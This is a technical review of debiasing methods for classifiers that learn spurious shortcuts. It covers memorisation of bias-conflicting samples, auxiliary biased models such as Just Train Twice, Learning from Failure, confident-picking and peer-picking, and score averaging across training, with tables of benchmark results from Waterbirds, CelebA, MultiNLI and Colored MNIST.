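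The simulation results were consistent with this account. When 10% of the points were bias-conflicting, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at around 55% for very large models. When the groups were balanced, or when the spurious features carried no information, larger models did better than smaller ones.

Here the core feature is so noisy that using it also requires memorisation. In the proof by Bayat and colleagues, the core feature is perfectly reliable, but the model still relies more on the shortcut because the shortcut is much larger. A noisy core feature therefore makes a model more likely to memorise the exceptions, but memorisation can happen without one.

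Sagawa and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a linear model with explicit noise features. With enough of these features, worst-group error is at least 2/3, while in a comparable case without them it is below 1/4. The proof requires that no more than 1 in 2,001 samples be bias-conflicting, a much smaller share than in the usual benchmarks.

To test this, they discarded samples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, which makes the shortcut useless. A large CelebA model trained on the remaining 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, and increasing model size now helped. The result supports the explanation, but the method needs group labels, so it doesn't help anyone searching for unlabelled exceptions.

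Later work has weakened the evidence for a link with size. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned pre-trained image and language models of several sizes after balancing the classes (not the groups), and larger models often had better worst-group accuracy. Pre-trained models may already have useful core features, so the number of parameters is a poor guide on its own.

Ordinary test data may not reveal the problem either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, a trade-off between avoiding a spurious correlation and reducing test loss. Relying on the correlation can improve predictions on new data with the same bias.

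### How much a ResNet-50 memorised on Waterbirds

You et al. looked for memorisation inside a trained network, and report their ResNet-50's training and test accuracy in each Waterbirds group. The gaps and the counts of misclassified images below follow from those accuracies and the group sizes.

| Group | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Misclassified training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
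| Landbird on land | 97.3 | 97.0 | 0.4 | 93 of 3,498 |
| Waterbird on water | 97.6 | 96.3 | 1.4 | 25 of 1,057 |
| Landbird on water | 47.8 | 35.7 | 12.2 | 96 of 184 |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6 | 57.0 | 12.7 | 17 of 56 |

Feldman's memorisation score averaged about 0.12 in each of the bias-conflicting groups and close to zero in the others. As the theory predicts, the network memorised mainly the exceptions, but it memorised them only partly and still misclassified about half of the landbirds on water in its training set.

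A list of this network's misclassified training images would contain 113 of the 240 bias-conflicting images and 118 bias-aligned ones, for a precision of 49% and a recall of 47%. If the network had misclassified bias-conflicting training images at the same rate as bias-conflicting test images, the list would have contained about 142 of them, for a recall of 59%. Memorisation therefore kept about 30 bias-conflicting images off the list. Another 98 or so would have been missing even without memorisation, because the network had learnt enough about birds to classify many bias-conflicting images correctly.

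To locate the memorisation, You and colleagues set individual channels to zero and measured how training accuracy changed. A channel is one of the feature maps that a convolutional layer computes. For each group, they chose the channels with the largest gradient of that group's loss or, in a second version, the channels with the largest weights. Zeroing up to three channels changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 points for a bias-conflicting group, but by at most 2.15 points for a bias-aligned group. On CelebA, zeroing one channel changed training accuracy by 10.24 points for blond men and by 0.26 to 4.85 points for the other groups.

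These differences may arise simply because the network is less certain about bias-conflicting images, so that any disturbance changes more of its predictions for them. Test accuracy helps to distinguish this from memorisation. The network can't have memorised the test images, but if uncertainty is the cause, its predictions for them should change too. When You and colleagues removed the three channels with the largest weights, accuracy on waterbirds on land changed by 10.72 points in training but only 0.31 in the test set. This fits memorisation, although 10.72 points is only six of the 56 training images. For landbirds on water, the change was 1.63 points in training and 2.17 in the test set, which looks more like general uncertainty.

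You and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to make its features match those of a copy without the most critical channels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. The starting figure is far above the 35.7% in the table, so this was a different trained network. The gain depended heavily on the settings. After ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of twenty, worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, lower than without fine-tuning.

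### Confining memorisation to chosen units

Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, began with a similar test on CelebA. They took pictures of 100 blond men and 100 people from the other groups. For each picture, they removed units from a ResNet-50 one by one until its prediction changed, while trying to preserve its predictions for a random batch of other pictures. Changing the prediction for a blond man required removing considerably fewer units. Removing the units found for a blond man also improved worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75% of cases. Much of what the network had stored in those units therefore harmed its predictions for similar unseen pictures.

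Before training, their method sets aside some units in one layer for memorisation. The other units are shared and active for every sample, while each sample gets its own fixed random selection of the memorising units. If 20% of a 1,000-unit layer is shared and each sample uses 20% of the rest, there are 200 shared units and each sample also uses about 160 of the other 800. During training, the network can store a sample's peculiarities in its selected memorising units. At test time, the method switches off all the memorising units.

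On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was about 45% with the memorising units switched on, much like an ordinary network, and about 80% with them off. The improvement was smaller in a benchmark where the researchers chose the settings by worst-class accuracy instead of using group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | FairDropout |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 69.1 | 75.6 |
| Waterbirds | 57.6 | 77.8 |
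| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 66.4 | 70.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6 | 70.6 |

The method can't guarantee that the shared units don't memorise. In a separate CelebA comparison, increasing the shared part from 20% to 50% of the layer reduced worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 56.1%. This may be because a larger shared part also has room to memorise, but Nanfack and Belilovsky leave the question open.

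The CelebA result is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the argument by Bayat and colleagues. FairDropout makes memorisation easy during training, so by that argument training should put little pressure on the shared units to learn the core feature. Yet these units classify most blond men correctly once the memorising units are switched off. CelebA may be a mild case, because gender is a strong cue only for men and the network was already pre-trained on ImageNet.

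An auxiliary model used for scoring has to rely on the shortcut without memorising the exceptions. With its memorising units on, FairDropout can fit the exceptions, here blond men, and give them low scores. Turning those units off does not solve this, because the model then recognises many blond men by their hair and still gives them low scores.

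## Can early stopping, a special loss or a small network prevent memorisation?

A network needs time to memorise its exceptions, so the simplest remedy is to stop training the auxiliary model before it does. Another is to change the loss so that exceptions influence the model less, and a third is to use a network too small to memorise them.

### Stopping early

Just Train Twice (Liu et al., 2021) trains a second network with repeated copies of the training examples that the first network misclassified. The method depends on stopping the first network's training early. If that network trained until it had fitted every example, there would be no misclassified examples to repeat, and the second run would be ordinary training.

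They tested this on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words are a shortcut to "contradicts". CivilComments uses the toxic-comment task described earlier.

| Dataset | Epochs for first network | Copies of each listed sample | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Just Train Twice (%) | GroupDRO with true groups (%) |
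|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

The CivilComments result is less impressive than it looks. Liu and colleagues note that just balancing the two labels does about as well as GroupDRO on that dataset.

The number of epochs doesn't carry over from one dataset to another. With the batch sizes used, 60 epochs on Waterbirds is about 4,500 training steps, while a single epoch on CelebA is about 1,270. Even on Waterbirds, when Liu and colleagues varied the stopping point between 20 and 100 epochs, worst-group accuracy was high only from 40 to 60.

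A network trained for too long memorises exceptions, which then drop off the list, but stopping too early fills the list with samples that the network hasn't learnt yet for other reasons. The CelebA list contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of it. The published figures imply a list of roughly 14,000 images, about three quarters of them blond women, for whom the shortcut gives the right answer. Nearly half of the blond women in the training set were on it. Liu and colleagues suspect that this happens because blond hair is the rarer label. The MultiNLI list contained about 30% of the training set, and the worst group made up only 2.2% of the list, compared with 1.0% of the full training set.

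In 2024, Pezeshki and colleagues used Waterbirds to measure how much accuracy suffers when training stops too early or too late. They plotted the final worst-group accuracy of an earlier two-stage method against the stopping point of its first stage.

| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61 |
| Two-stage method without early stopping | 68 |
| Two-stage method, stopped at the best moment | 79 |
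| GroupDRO with true group labels | 87 |

Exact stopping recovered 18 of the 26 points between ordinary training and GroupDRO, while training without it recovered only 7. Pezeshki and colleagues label the curve "prior work" and don't name the method. Their ordinary network starts more than 11 points lower than Liu and colleagues' does, so the 79% doesn't contradict the 86.7% in the first table. The 11-point drop without exact stopping is the useful figure because both results come from one set-up.

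Just Train Twice also used restraints other than early stopping. On Waterbirds, its tuned version used a weight decay of 1, while the ordinary network it was compared with used 0.0001 and a learning rate 100 times higher. Both stages of Just Train Twice used the same settings, so some of the gain may come from stronger regularisation of the final classifier rather than a better list.

Researchers still use the one-epoch recipe. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, de Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) switch off neurons and filters in an ordinarily trained network until the remainder relies less on the bias attribute. Their method normally needs bias labels, but on CelebA they also trained a second network for one epoch and used its predictions as the labels. Accuracy on an unbiased test set was 87.5%, compared with 76.5% for the original network. The 87.5% is an average over the three best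 runs, so it overstates the method's typical accuracy, but it suggests that one epoch is still workable on this dataset.

*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) describes one-epoch training as an ad hoc solution for particular datasets, and notes that auxiliary models can memorise bias-conflicting samples within very few epochs.

### A loss that favours easy samples

Nam and colleagues took another route in Learning from Failure in 2020. Their auxiliary model trains for as long as the final classifier, but with the generalised cross-entropy loss:

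(1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the probability of the labelled class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1, it is 1 − p, the bias-conflict score.

The effect of q is easiest to see in the gradient. For any network parameter θ, the chain rule gives

∂/∂θ [(1 − p^q)/q] = −p^(q−1) · ∂p/∂θ = p^q · [−(1/p) · ∂p/∂θ]

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the gradient of −log p, so the gradient of the new loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. Samples with a high p keep almost all of their gradient, while samples with a low p lose most of it. Early in training, when the shortcut has begun to work, this strengthens it further.

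Under cross-entropy, the gradient on the logit of a sample's labelled class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that class. Under the new loss, the size is p^q(1 − p). The table uses q = 0.7.

| Probability of labelled class | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under generalised cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.117 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.316 |
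| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

Under cross-entropy, a green zero at p = 0.05 pulls 19 times as hard as a red zero at p = 0.95. Under the new loss, it still pulls 2.4 times as hard. No permitted value of q reverses the order, because even at q = 1 the pull is p(1 − p), which is the same for both images.

The loss therefore delays memorisation without preventing it. The delay can be long if the model becomes very sure of its mistake, since almost no pull is left at p = 0.001. But the red zeros also stop pulling once the model has fitted them, and then even a weak pull from the green zero can matter. That pull grows as the model starts to memorise the green zero, which speeds up the memorisation. The pull peaks at p = q/(1 + q), or 0.41 here, where it is 2.7 times as strong as at p = 0.05.

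To test how much the special loss contributed, Nam and colleagues replaced it with cross-entropy in the auxiliary model and changed nothing else.

| Unbiased accuracy at ρ = 99% (%) | Ordinary training | Cross-entropy auxiliary model | Generalised cross-entropy auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 50.3 | 49.9 | 74.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, first version | 22.7 | 25.2 | 41.4 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, second version | 20.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 |

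Nearly all of the gain disappeared without the special loss, but the experiment can't show whether the loss worked by preventing memorisation. A model trained with cross-entropy also learns some of the intended task, which lowers the scores of bias-conflicting samples too. On Colored MNIST, the ordinary network classified about half of the bias-conflicting digits correctly, while the auxiliary model with the special loss was close to guessing.

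Results from other researchers are more mixed. When Liu and colleagues tuned q for each dataset, the best value was 0.5 on Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments, a value at which the loss is nearly identical to cross-entropy. Compared with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 77.2% on CelebA, but only from 57.4% to 58.8% on CivilComments.

The method can also fail when there are too few exceptions. De Moura Matos and colleagues compare methods on Biased MNIST, which has digits on coloured backgrounds. At ρ = 99.5%, Learning from Failure reaches 90.3% accuracy, against 75.1% for ordinary training. At ρ = 99.7%, it reaches 63.7%, against 66.1%. Either memorisation or a shortage of useful samples could explain the drop.

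They also report results for a dataset with two shortcuts. Each digit has one background colour on the left and another on the right, and both usually match the label. If only the left colour is misleading, an ordinary network gets 30.3% right and Learning from Failure gets 98.6%. If only the right colour is misleading, the ordinary network gets 97.2% and Learning from Failure gets 4.7%. The auxiliary model had evidently learnt the left colour, and the final classifier avoided it and relied on the right one instead.

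In 2025, Lin and colleagues used the loss with q = 0.7 for speech emotion recognition and trained all their models to convergence. They measured, among other things, the gap between men and women in the share of emotions correctly detected. With one set of speech features and a 20-to-1 gender imbalance, Learning from Failure reduced this gap from 0.19 to 0.18 on podcast recordings and from 0.28 to 0.27 on acted speech. Reweighting with true gender labels reduced it to 0.08 on the podcasts and 0.17 on the acted speech. With a second set of features, the gains were somewhat larger on the podcasts but absent on the acted speech.

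### Small networks and small training sets

A network with few parameters can't store a separate detail for every exception. Pezeshki and colleagues list several methods that limit the auxiliary model's capacity, including one that uses few parameters and one that uses strong weight decay. Weight decay is less dependable than a small network. In experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, Inception still fitted random labels when trained with weight decay.

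Much of the evidence on small auxiliary models comes from language tasks. In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) trained a language model with 4 million parameters on MultiNLI and used it to correct one with 110 million. The small model reached 67% accuracy on ordinary test pairs, and the large one 84%. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training samples that the small model got wrong with high confidence. In 43% it had predicted "contradicts" for a sentence with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted "follows" for two sentences that shared many words. Both are known shortcuts in this dataset, so at least the most confident errors came mostly from shortcuts.

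They train the large model with a product of experts, which adds the two models' logits and computes the loss on the sum. Only the large model's parameters change. Suppose there are two classes and the large model gives them equal logits. If the small model's logit is 4 higher for the correct class than for the wrong one, the combined probability of the correct class is 0.98, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the large model's logit for that class has a magnitude of only 0.02. If the small model's logit is 4 higher for the wrong class, the magnitude is 0.98.

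They tested the result on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap. In half of the pairs, the overlap suggests the wrong answer, and accuracy on these rose from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the other half, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary pairs.

The auxiliary model's size matters a great deal. With an auxiliary model of 41 million parameters, the final model got 97% on the misleading half of HANS, but only 3% on the other half and 28% on ordinary pairs, where guessing would give about 33%. Sanh and colleagues explain that the larger auxiliary model is confidently right about most samples, so these contribute little to training. The few samples it gets confidently wrong dominate, and the final model learns to answer against the cue.

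A model that is too weak also fails on bias-aligned samples that are merely hard. The 4-million-parameter model got a third of the ordinary MultiNLI pairs wrong, and there is no reason to think all of those are exceptions to a shortcut. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, its F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) was 41.1, compared with 88.7 for the large model. Training against the small model lowered the large model's score on ordinary questions by 5.6 points. On two sets with distracting sentences, the large model's score rose by 0.9 points on one and fell by 0.4 on the other. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model had also learnt useful information here, which the large model then learnt not to use.

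*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) limited the auxiliary model's training data instead of its size. The auxiliary model was as large as the final one, but it trained for several epochs on a small random subset of the data (2,000 samples for MultiNLI). It then scored the samples outside that subset, which it could not have memorised.

They had first considered an early checkpoint, but its predictions were too uncertain. After one pass through 5,000 samples, the model typically gave its preferred class a probability of about 0.4. With three classes, the score is then 0.6 when the preferred class is correct and about 0.7 when it is wrong, so weights based on the score would hardly differ. Training for three epochs on 2,000 samples instead produced confident predictions. Weighting samples by the resulting scores raised accuracy on HANS from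 61.5% to 68.6%, close to the 69.2% that earlier work achieved with a hand-made model of the word-overlap shortcut.

Two later methods modify the small model. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, build it from the main model's own shallow layers and train both together. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, add a small yes-or-no classifier for each class. They had found that a model trained with the usual softmax over all classes became confident on bias-conflicting samples sooner than one trained on yes-or-no questions, and stayed less confident on bias-aligned ones. They also compare all four approaches.

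| Auxiliary model | Ordinary MultiNLI pairs (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 62.4 |
| Full-size, trained on a small subset | 81.9 | 66.8 |
| Small network | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| Shallow layers of the main model | 83.2 | 71.2 |
| Small network with one classifier per class | 82.7 | 72.6 |

Without the separate classifiers, the last method scored 68.5% on HANS, so most of its advantage over a plain small network came from changing the training task, not size. It also weights samples by a power of the auxiliary model's probability, much as generalised cross-entropy does. A power of 0.2 worked best, and accuracy fell on both test sets when Jeon and colleagues raised it further.

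Ciranni and colleagues consider how to train the auxiliary model reliably an open issue, and propose keeping the real exceptions out of its training data. They train an image generator on the biased dataset, use it to produce new pictures of each class, and train the auxiliary model only on those. If nearly all the cows in the dataset stand on grass, nearly all the generated cows should too. The auxiliary model can't memorise a real cow on sand that it has never seen, but the method depends on the generator not producing such cows itself. Ciranni and colleagues expect the generator to leave them out when at least about 95% of the training samples are bias-aligned.

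## What is gained by updating only on samples the model is confident about?

Ciranni and colleagues keep real exceptions out of the auxiliary model's training data by generating new pictures. Zhao and colleagues use a simpler rule, confident-picking, based on the auxiliary model's own predictions. A sample enters the update only if the model already gives its labelled class a probability above a threshold η, or equivalently, if its bias-conflict score s is below 1 − η.

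Once the model relies on colour, red zeros pass the confidence test and green zeros do not affect the training step. The test runs each time a sample appears in a batch, so nobody has to decide in advance which samples to leave out.

### Closing the gate or shrinking the weight

Generalised cross-entropy, the loss used by Nam and colleagues, also reduces the influence of samples that conflict with the bias, but never to zero. This difference matters most late in training, when the bias-aligned samples produce almost no gradient.

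The table shows the summed sizes of the gradients on the labelled classes' logits for an example batch of 256 Colored MNIST images at ρ = 98%, with about 251 bias-aligned images and 5 bias-conflicting ones. The calculation uses q = 0.7 for the special loss, and η = 0.5 with ordinary cross-entropy for confident-picking.

| Training rule | 251 aligned images at p = 0.99 | 251 aligned images at p = 0.999 | 5 conflicting images at p = 0.05 |
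|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.51 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 2.49 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Confident-picking | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0 |

Under cross-entropy, when the 251 other images are at p = 0.99, the five exceptions together contribute almost twice as much to the update as those images do. The special loss prevents this for a while, but once the aligned images reach p = 0.999, the exceptions again contribute more than all the rest combined. If the model updates only on samples it is confident about, the exceptions contribute nothing while they stay below the confidence threshold, however long training lasts.

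Confident-picking excludes most exceptions completely, but it does not reduce the pull of the few that pass the threshold. For those, it protects less than the special loss does. A green zero at p = 0.51 has a pull of 0.49 under confident-picking, compared with 0.31 under the special loss.

Zhao and colleagues compared confident-picking with the special loss by average precision, using scores averaged over the whole of training. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, an ordinary auxiliary model reached 53.8%, the special loss 89.3% and confident-picking 95.0%. On Biased CelebA, the figures were 46.5%, 52.1% and 61.5%. Shrinking the exceptions' weight therefore brought most of the gain on the digits, but more than half of the gain on the faces appeared only with confident-picking.

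### What η should be

Zhao and colleagues set the confidence threshold η to 0.5 on Colored MNIST, 0.1 on both versions of Corrupted CIFAR-10, and 0.9 on Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA. They relate the choice to the number of classes and the difficulty of the task. With two classes, a model that has learned nothing assigns each a probability of about 0.5, so the threshold has to be well above that to indicate confidence. With ten classes, 0.5 is already far above chance.

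On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the threshold η = 0.1 requires little confidence. An image can pass even if the model gives its labelled class a probability barely above chance and prefers another class.

As η approaches 0, nearly every sample enters the update, including the bias-conflicting ones. The model memorises them, so their scores fall and recall drops. As η approaches 1, the update excludes most samples, including bias-aligned ones that are merely hard, such as an untidy red zero. The model never learns these, so their scores stay high and precision drops.

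Zhao and colleagues found that performance on Colored MNIST stayed high over a fairly wide range of η around 0.5. An earlier version of their paper, which used η = 0.05 on the same dataset, gives this some further support. At ρ = 98%, the complete method found 84.2% of the bias-conflicting samples with that setting and 84.8% with the later one, both at 99.9% precision. This isn't a clean test of the threshold, because the two versions also differ in other ways. Ordinary training reached 61.5% unbiased accuracy in the earlier version and 73.6% in the later one.

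### How does training start?

The rule can prevent an untrained network from learning. With ten classes, such a network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so at η = 0.5 no Colored MNIST image would pass. The gradient would be zero, and the network would never change. Every image would keep a score of about 0.9. Zhao and colleagues flag samples with a score of at least 0.8, so they would have flagged the entire dataset.

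The two-class datasets have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues start from a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet, but the new task requires a new last layer, which at first will typically give probabilities much closer to 0.5 than to 0.9.

Training evidently did start, since the reported precision on Colored MNIST is 99.9%. A short warm-up of ordinary training on all samples would be enough to start it, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe one. Their algorithm takes two "initial models" as input, and these could already have had some training. The length of any warm-up matters for reproducing the method because, like the stopping point in Just Train Twice, it involves a trade-off between too little training and too much.

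At η = 0.1 the network could start training without help. The ten probabilities add up to one, so unless they are all equal, some are above 0.1 and some below. But the first updates would use only images from classes that happen to get a higher probability from the random starting weights.

The earlier setting of η = 0.05 avoids this problem for ten classes. Nearly every image passes the gate at first, so training begins normally. As the model learns the colours, it gives the green zeros' labelled class a lower probability, and the gate excludes those that fall below 0.05. But the threshold is low enough that a green zero at p = 0.08 is still used in every update.

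### Exceptions that get through

A green zero can cross the confidence threshold without ever being used in an update. Red zeros also teach the network something about the shape of a zero, and this may be enough for a very clear green zero to cross. Others may cross during a warm-up.

Once a green zero's probability is above the threshold, the model trains on it, and each update on it raises that probability further. Updates on other samples can still lower the probability, but updates on the green zero now counteract them. Zhao and colleagues write that "the memorization will be strengthened with continuous training". The mistake can't be detected from a single model's probabilities, since a memorised green zero and an ordinary red zero both have a high probability for their labelled class.

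### Two models that check each other

Peer-picking adds a second auxiliary model to detect such cases. It has the same architecture as the first and trains on the same batches, but starts from different random weights. Zhao and colleagues expect the two models to memorise different exceptions, because a deep network can reach different solutions from different starting points. Both should still learn the shortcut because it is easy.

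For each sample in a batch, both models compute the probability of the labelled class and compare it with η, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Above η in model A? | Above η in model B? | Update to A | Update to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Gradient descent | Gradient descent |
| No | No | None | None |
| Yes | No | Gradient ascent | None |
| No | Yes | None | Gradient ascent |

Gradient descent, the usual training step, lowers the loss on a sample. Gradient ascent raises the loss, which makes the model less likely to predict the labelled class. If only model A is confident about a sample, the method treats that confidence as a sign of memorisation and uses gradient ascent to make A unlearn the sample, without updating model B on it.

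Here is an invented batch of four images, with η = 0.5 and cross-entropy loss. The last column is the bias-conflict score, which in this method is one minus the mean of the two probabilities.

| Image (all labelled "zero") | p in A | p in B | Update to A | Update to B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neat red zero | 0.95 | 0.93 | Descent | Descent | 0.06 |
| Green zero | 0.05 | 0.07 | None | None | 0.94 |
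| Green zero that A has memorised | 0.80 | 0.10 | Ascent | None | 0.55 |
| Untidy red zero | 0.40 | 0.60 | None | Ascent | 0.50 |

Model A adds its loss on the neat red zero (0.051), subtracts its loss on the memorised green zero (0.223) and divides by four, the batch size, to get −0.043. Model B adds 0.073 for the neat red zero, subtracts 0.511 for the untidy one and also divides by four, to get −0.110. Each model then takes an ordinary step to reduce its total. In a real batch of 256, descent on the bias-aligned images would normally outweigh ascent on the few others.

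B wrongly unlearns the untidy red zero, which is bias-aligned but hard to read, so the models disagree about it. At this point its score is close to that of the memorised green zero, and the method treats the two images alike. Later updates have to separate them. Training on other red zeros strengthens the link between red and "zero" in both models. This should lift the untidy red zero above the threshold in both, after which both descend on its loss. The same training does not help the models classify the green zero, because other digits train them to link green with a different label.

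### How far ascent goes

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so gradient ascent on a sample could go on indefinitely and damage the rest of the network. The threshold prevents this. Once model A's probability for the green zero drops to η, neither model is confident about the image, so both discard it.

Ascent works slowly on samples that a model has memorised thoroughly. Its pull, 1 − p, is only 0.01 at p = 0.99, compared with 0.20 at p = 0.80 and 0.49 at p = 0.51. The method is therefore better at catching an exception that has just crossed the threshold than one that has been above it for many epochs, which is another reason to keep any warm-up short.

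Ascent removes an exception from further training, but does not by itself give it a high score. At η = 0.5, ascent stops when the model's own probability is about 0.5. At η = 0.9, the setting for Biased Waterbirds and Biased CelebA, it stops at about 0.9, where that model alone would give a score of only 0.1. The remaining increase to the cut-off of 0.8 has to come from the shortcut.

An exception that both models have memorised doesn't get this treatment, because they agree on it and keep training on it. If each model independently memorised 10% of the 1,200 exceptions in Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%, about 12 would be in both sets, compared with 120 for one model alone. In practice the overlap will be larger, because some exceptions, such as a green zero with an unusually clear shape, are easy for any network, whatever its starting weights.

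### Borrowed from research on wrong labels

Both parts of peer-picking come from work on datasets with many wrong labels. The use of two networks follows *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), in which each network selects the samples in a batch with the smallest loss, which are most likely to have correct labels, and the other network trains on them. The two networks filter different errors, so a mistake by one doesn't simply reinforce itself. In peer-picking, by contrast, a sample must meet the criterion for both models before either trains on it.

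The use of gradient ascent follows *SIGUA* (Han, Niu and colleagues, 2020), which applies descent to samples that look clean and scaled-down ascent to those that look wrong. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm subtracts the full loss, without scaling it down.

A researcher with wrong labels uses these tools to train a network that ignores them and classifies new pictures well. A green zero has a correct label, so ignoring it makes the network worse at recognising digits. Peer-picking is used to make the auxiliary model worse in this way. The borrowed tools still cannot distinguish a bias conflict from a wrong label.

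### One, two or four models

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary models on Colored MNIST at ρ = 98%. Average precision was 95.0% with one model (confident-picking alone), 98.8% with two and 99.0% with four. The second model closes about three quarters of the gap to a perfect ranking. Going from two to four adds very little and doubles the training compute, so they use two. They don't say how the four-case rule extends to four models, for example whether all of them must agree on a sample or only a majority.

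On Biased CelebA, where the ranking is much less accurate, using a second model raised average precision from 61.5% to 67.6%. The difference is easier to understand by comparing recall at cut-offs where one model and two models have nearly the same precision.

| Dataset | Precision (%) | Recall with one model (%) | Recall with two models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ρ = 98% | about 99.9 | 67.9 | 84.8 |
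| Biased CelebA | about 79 | 39.6 | 50.0 |

On Colored MNIST, the second model found about 200 more of the 1,200 exceptions. The final classifier improved less, with unbiased accuracy rising from 88.9% to 89.5% on Colored MNIST and from 87.9% to 89.1% on Biased CelebA.

The second model seems to matter more when the confidence threshold is low. In the earlier version of the paper, with η = 0.05 and ρ = 99%, Zhao and colleagues report that the second model raised recall on Colored MNIST from 52.7% to 86.3%. A low threshold lets more exceptions into training, which leaves more mistakes for the second model to catch. But the share of exceptions also differed, so the threshold may not be the only reason.

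These comparisons also mix two effects. Adding a second model changes the training, through the four-case rule, and the scoring, because the score now averages two networks. Averaging alone could improve the ranking, since an exception that one network has memorised keeps at least a middling score if the other network still gets it wrong. Separating the effects would require averaging the scores of two independently trained models that each update only on samples they are confident about. Zhao and colleagues don't report that experiment, so we don't know how much gradient ascent contributes.

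*Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (2022) also relies on agreement between several biased models, giving more weight to samples that are difficult for the committee as a whole. It also passes knowledge from the main classifier back to the committee, which gradually becomes less biased and focuses on harder samples. On five real-world datasets, the method outperformed earlier ones that use no labels for the bias attribute, and sometimes even methods that do use them. This is compatible with the case for a strongly biased auxiliary model, because later in training the committee no longer measures only whether a sample contradicts the shortcut.

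### Filtering the data beforehand

BiasEnsemble (Lee et al., 2023) starts from the same concern as confident-picking. Earlier work had concentrated on training a better final classifier, whereas Lee and colleagues studied how the biased model is trained. They found that removing bias-conflicting samples from its training set was important for the final classifier's performance. These samples act as noise for a model that is supposed to learn the shortcut, because they lack the bias attribute that usually goes with their class.

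Before the main training begins, the method briefly trains several biased models and keeps the samples that most of them classify correctly with high confidence. The auxiliary model then trains only on this "bias-amplified" dataset, while the final classifier trains on all the data.

This avoids the problem of the first step, because the preliminary models train normally before anyone applies a threshold. It also prevents an excluded green zero from returning to training, whereas confident-picking can let an excluded sample back in at any time.

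The drawback of a fixed selection is that its mistakes are permanent. If a green zero passes the filter, the auxiliary model trains on it in every epoch and nothing makes the model unlearn it. An untidy red zero that fails the filter stays excluded, whereas confident-picking can admit it once the model has learnt the colours better. BiasEnsemble therefore depends heavily on the state of the preliminary models when they select the samples, and hence on how long they have trained.

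## Why average the score over the whole of training?

BiasEnsemble makes its selection at one moment, and a score taken from a single checkpoint depends on timing in the same way. Taken too late, it no longer separates the memorised exceptions from the other samples. Finding the best moment is laborious, so Zhao and colleagues average the scores from the whole of training, a technique they call epoch-ensemble:

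s̄(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_k [1 − p_k(y | x)]

Here p_k is the auxiliary model's probability at checkpoint k (the mean if there are two models), and K is the number of checkpoints. Scoring normally happens once per epoch, so K is 200 on Colored MNIST and 100 on Biased CelebA.

Here are two invented images scored at five checkpoints.

| Image (both labelled "zero") | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
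| Red zero | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Green zero | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

At the last checkpoint the scores are 0.01 and 0.02, a difference too small to be useful. At ρ = 98%, Colored MNIST has 58,800 bias-aligned images. If only 3% of them score above 0.02, 1,764 aligned images rank ahead of this green zero, which is more than the 1,200 exceptions in the whole dataset. The averages are much further apart because they include the early checkpoints, when the model got the green zero wrong.

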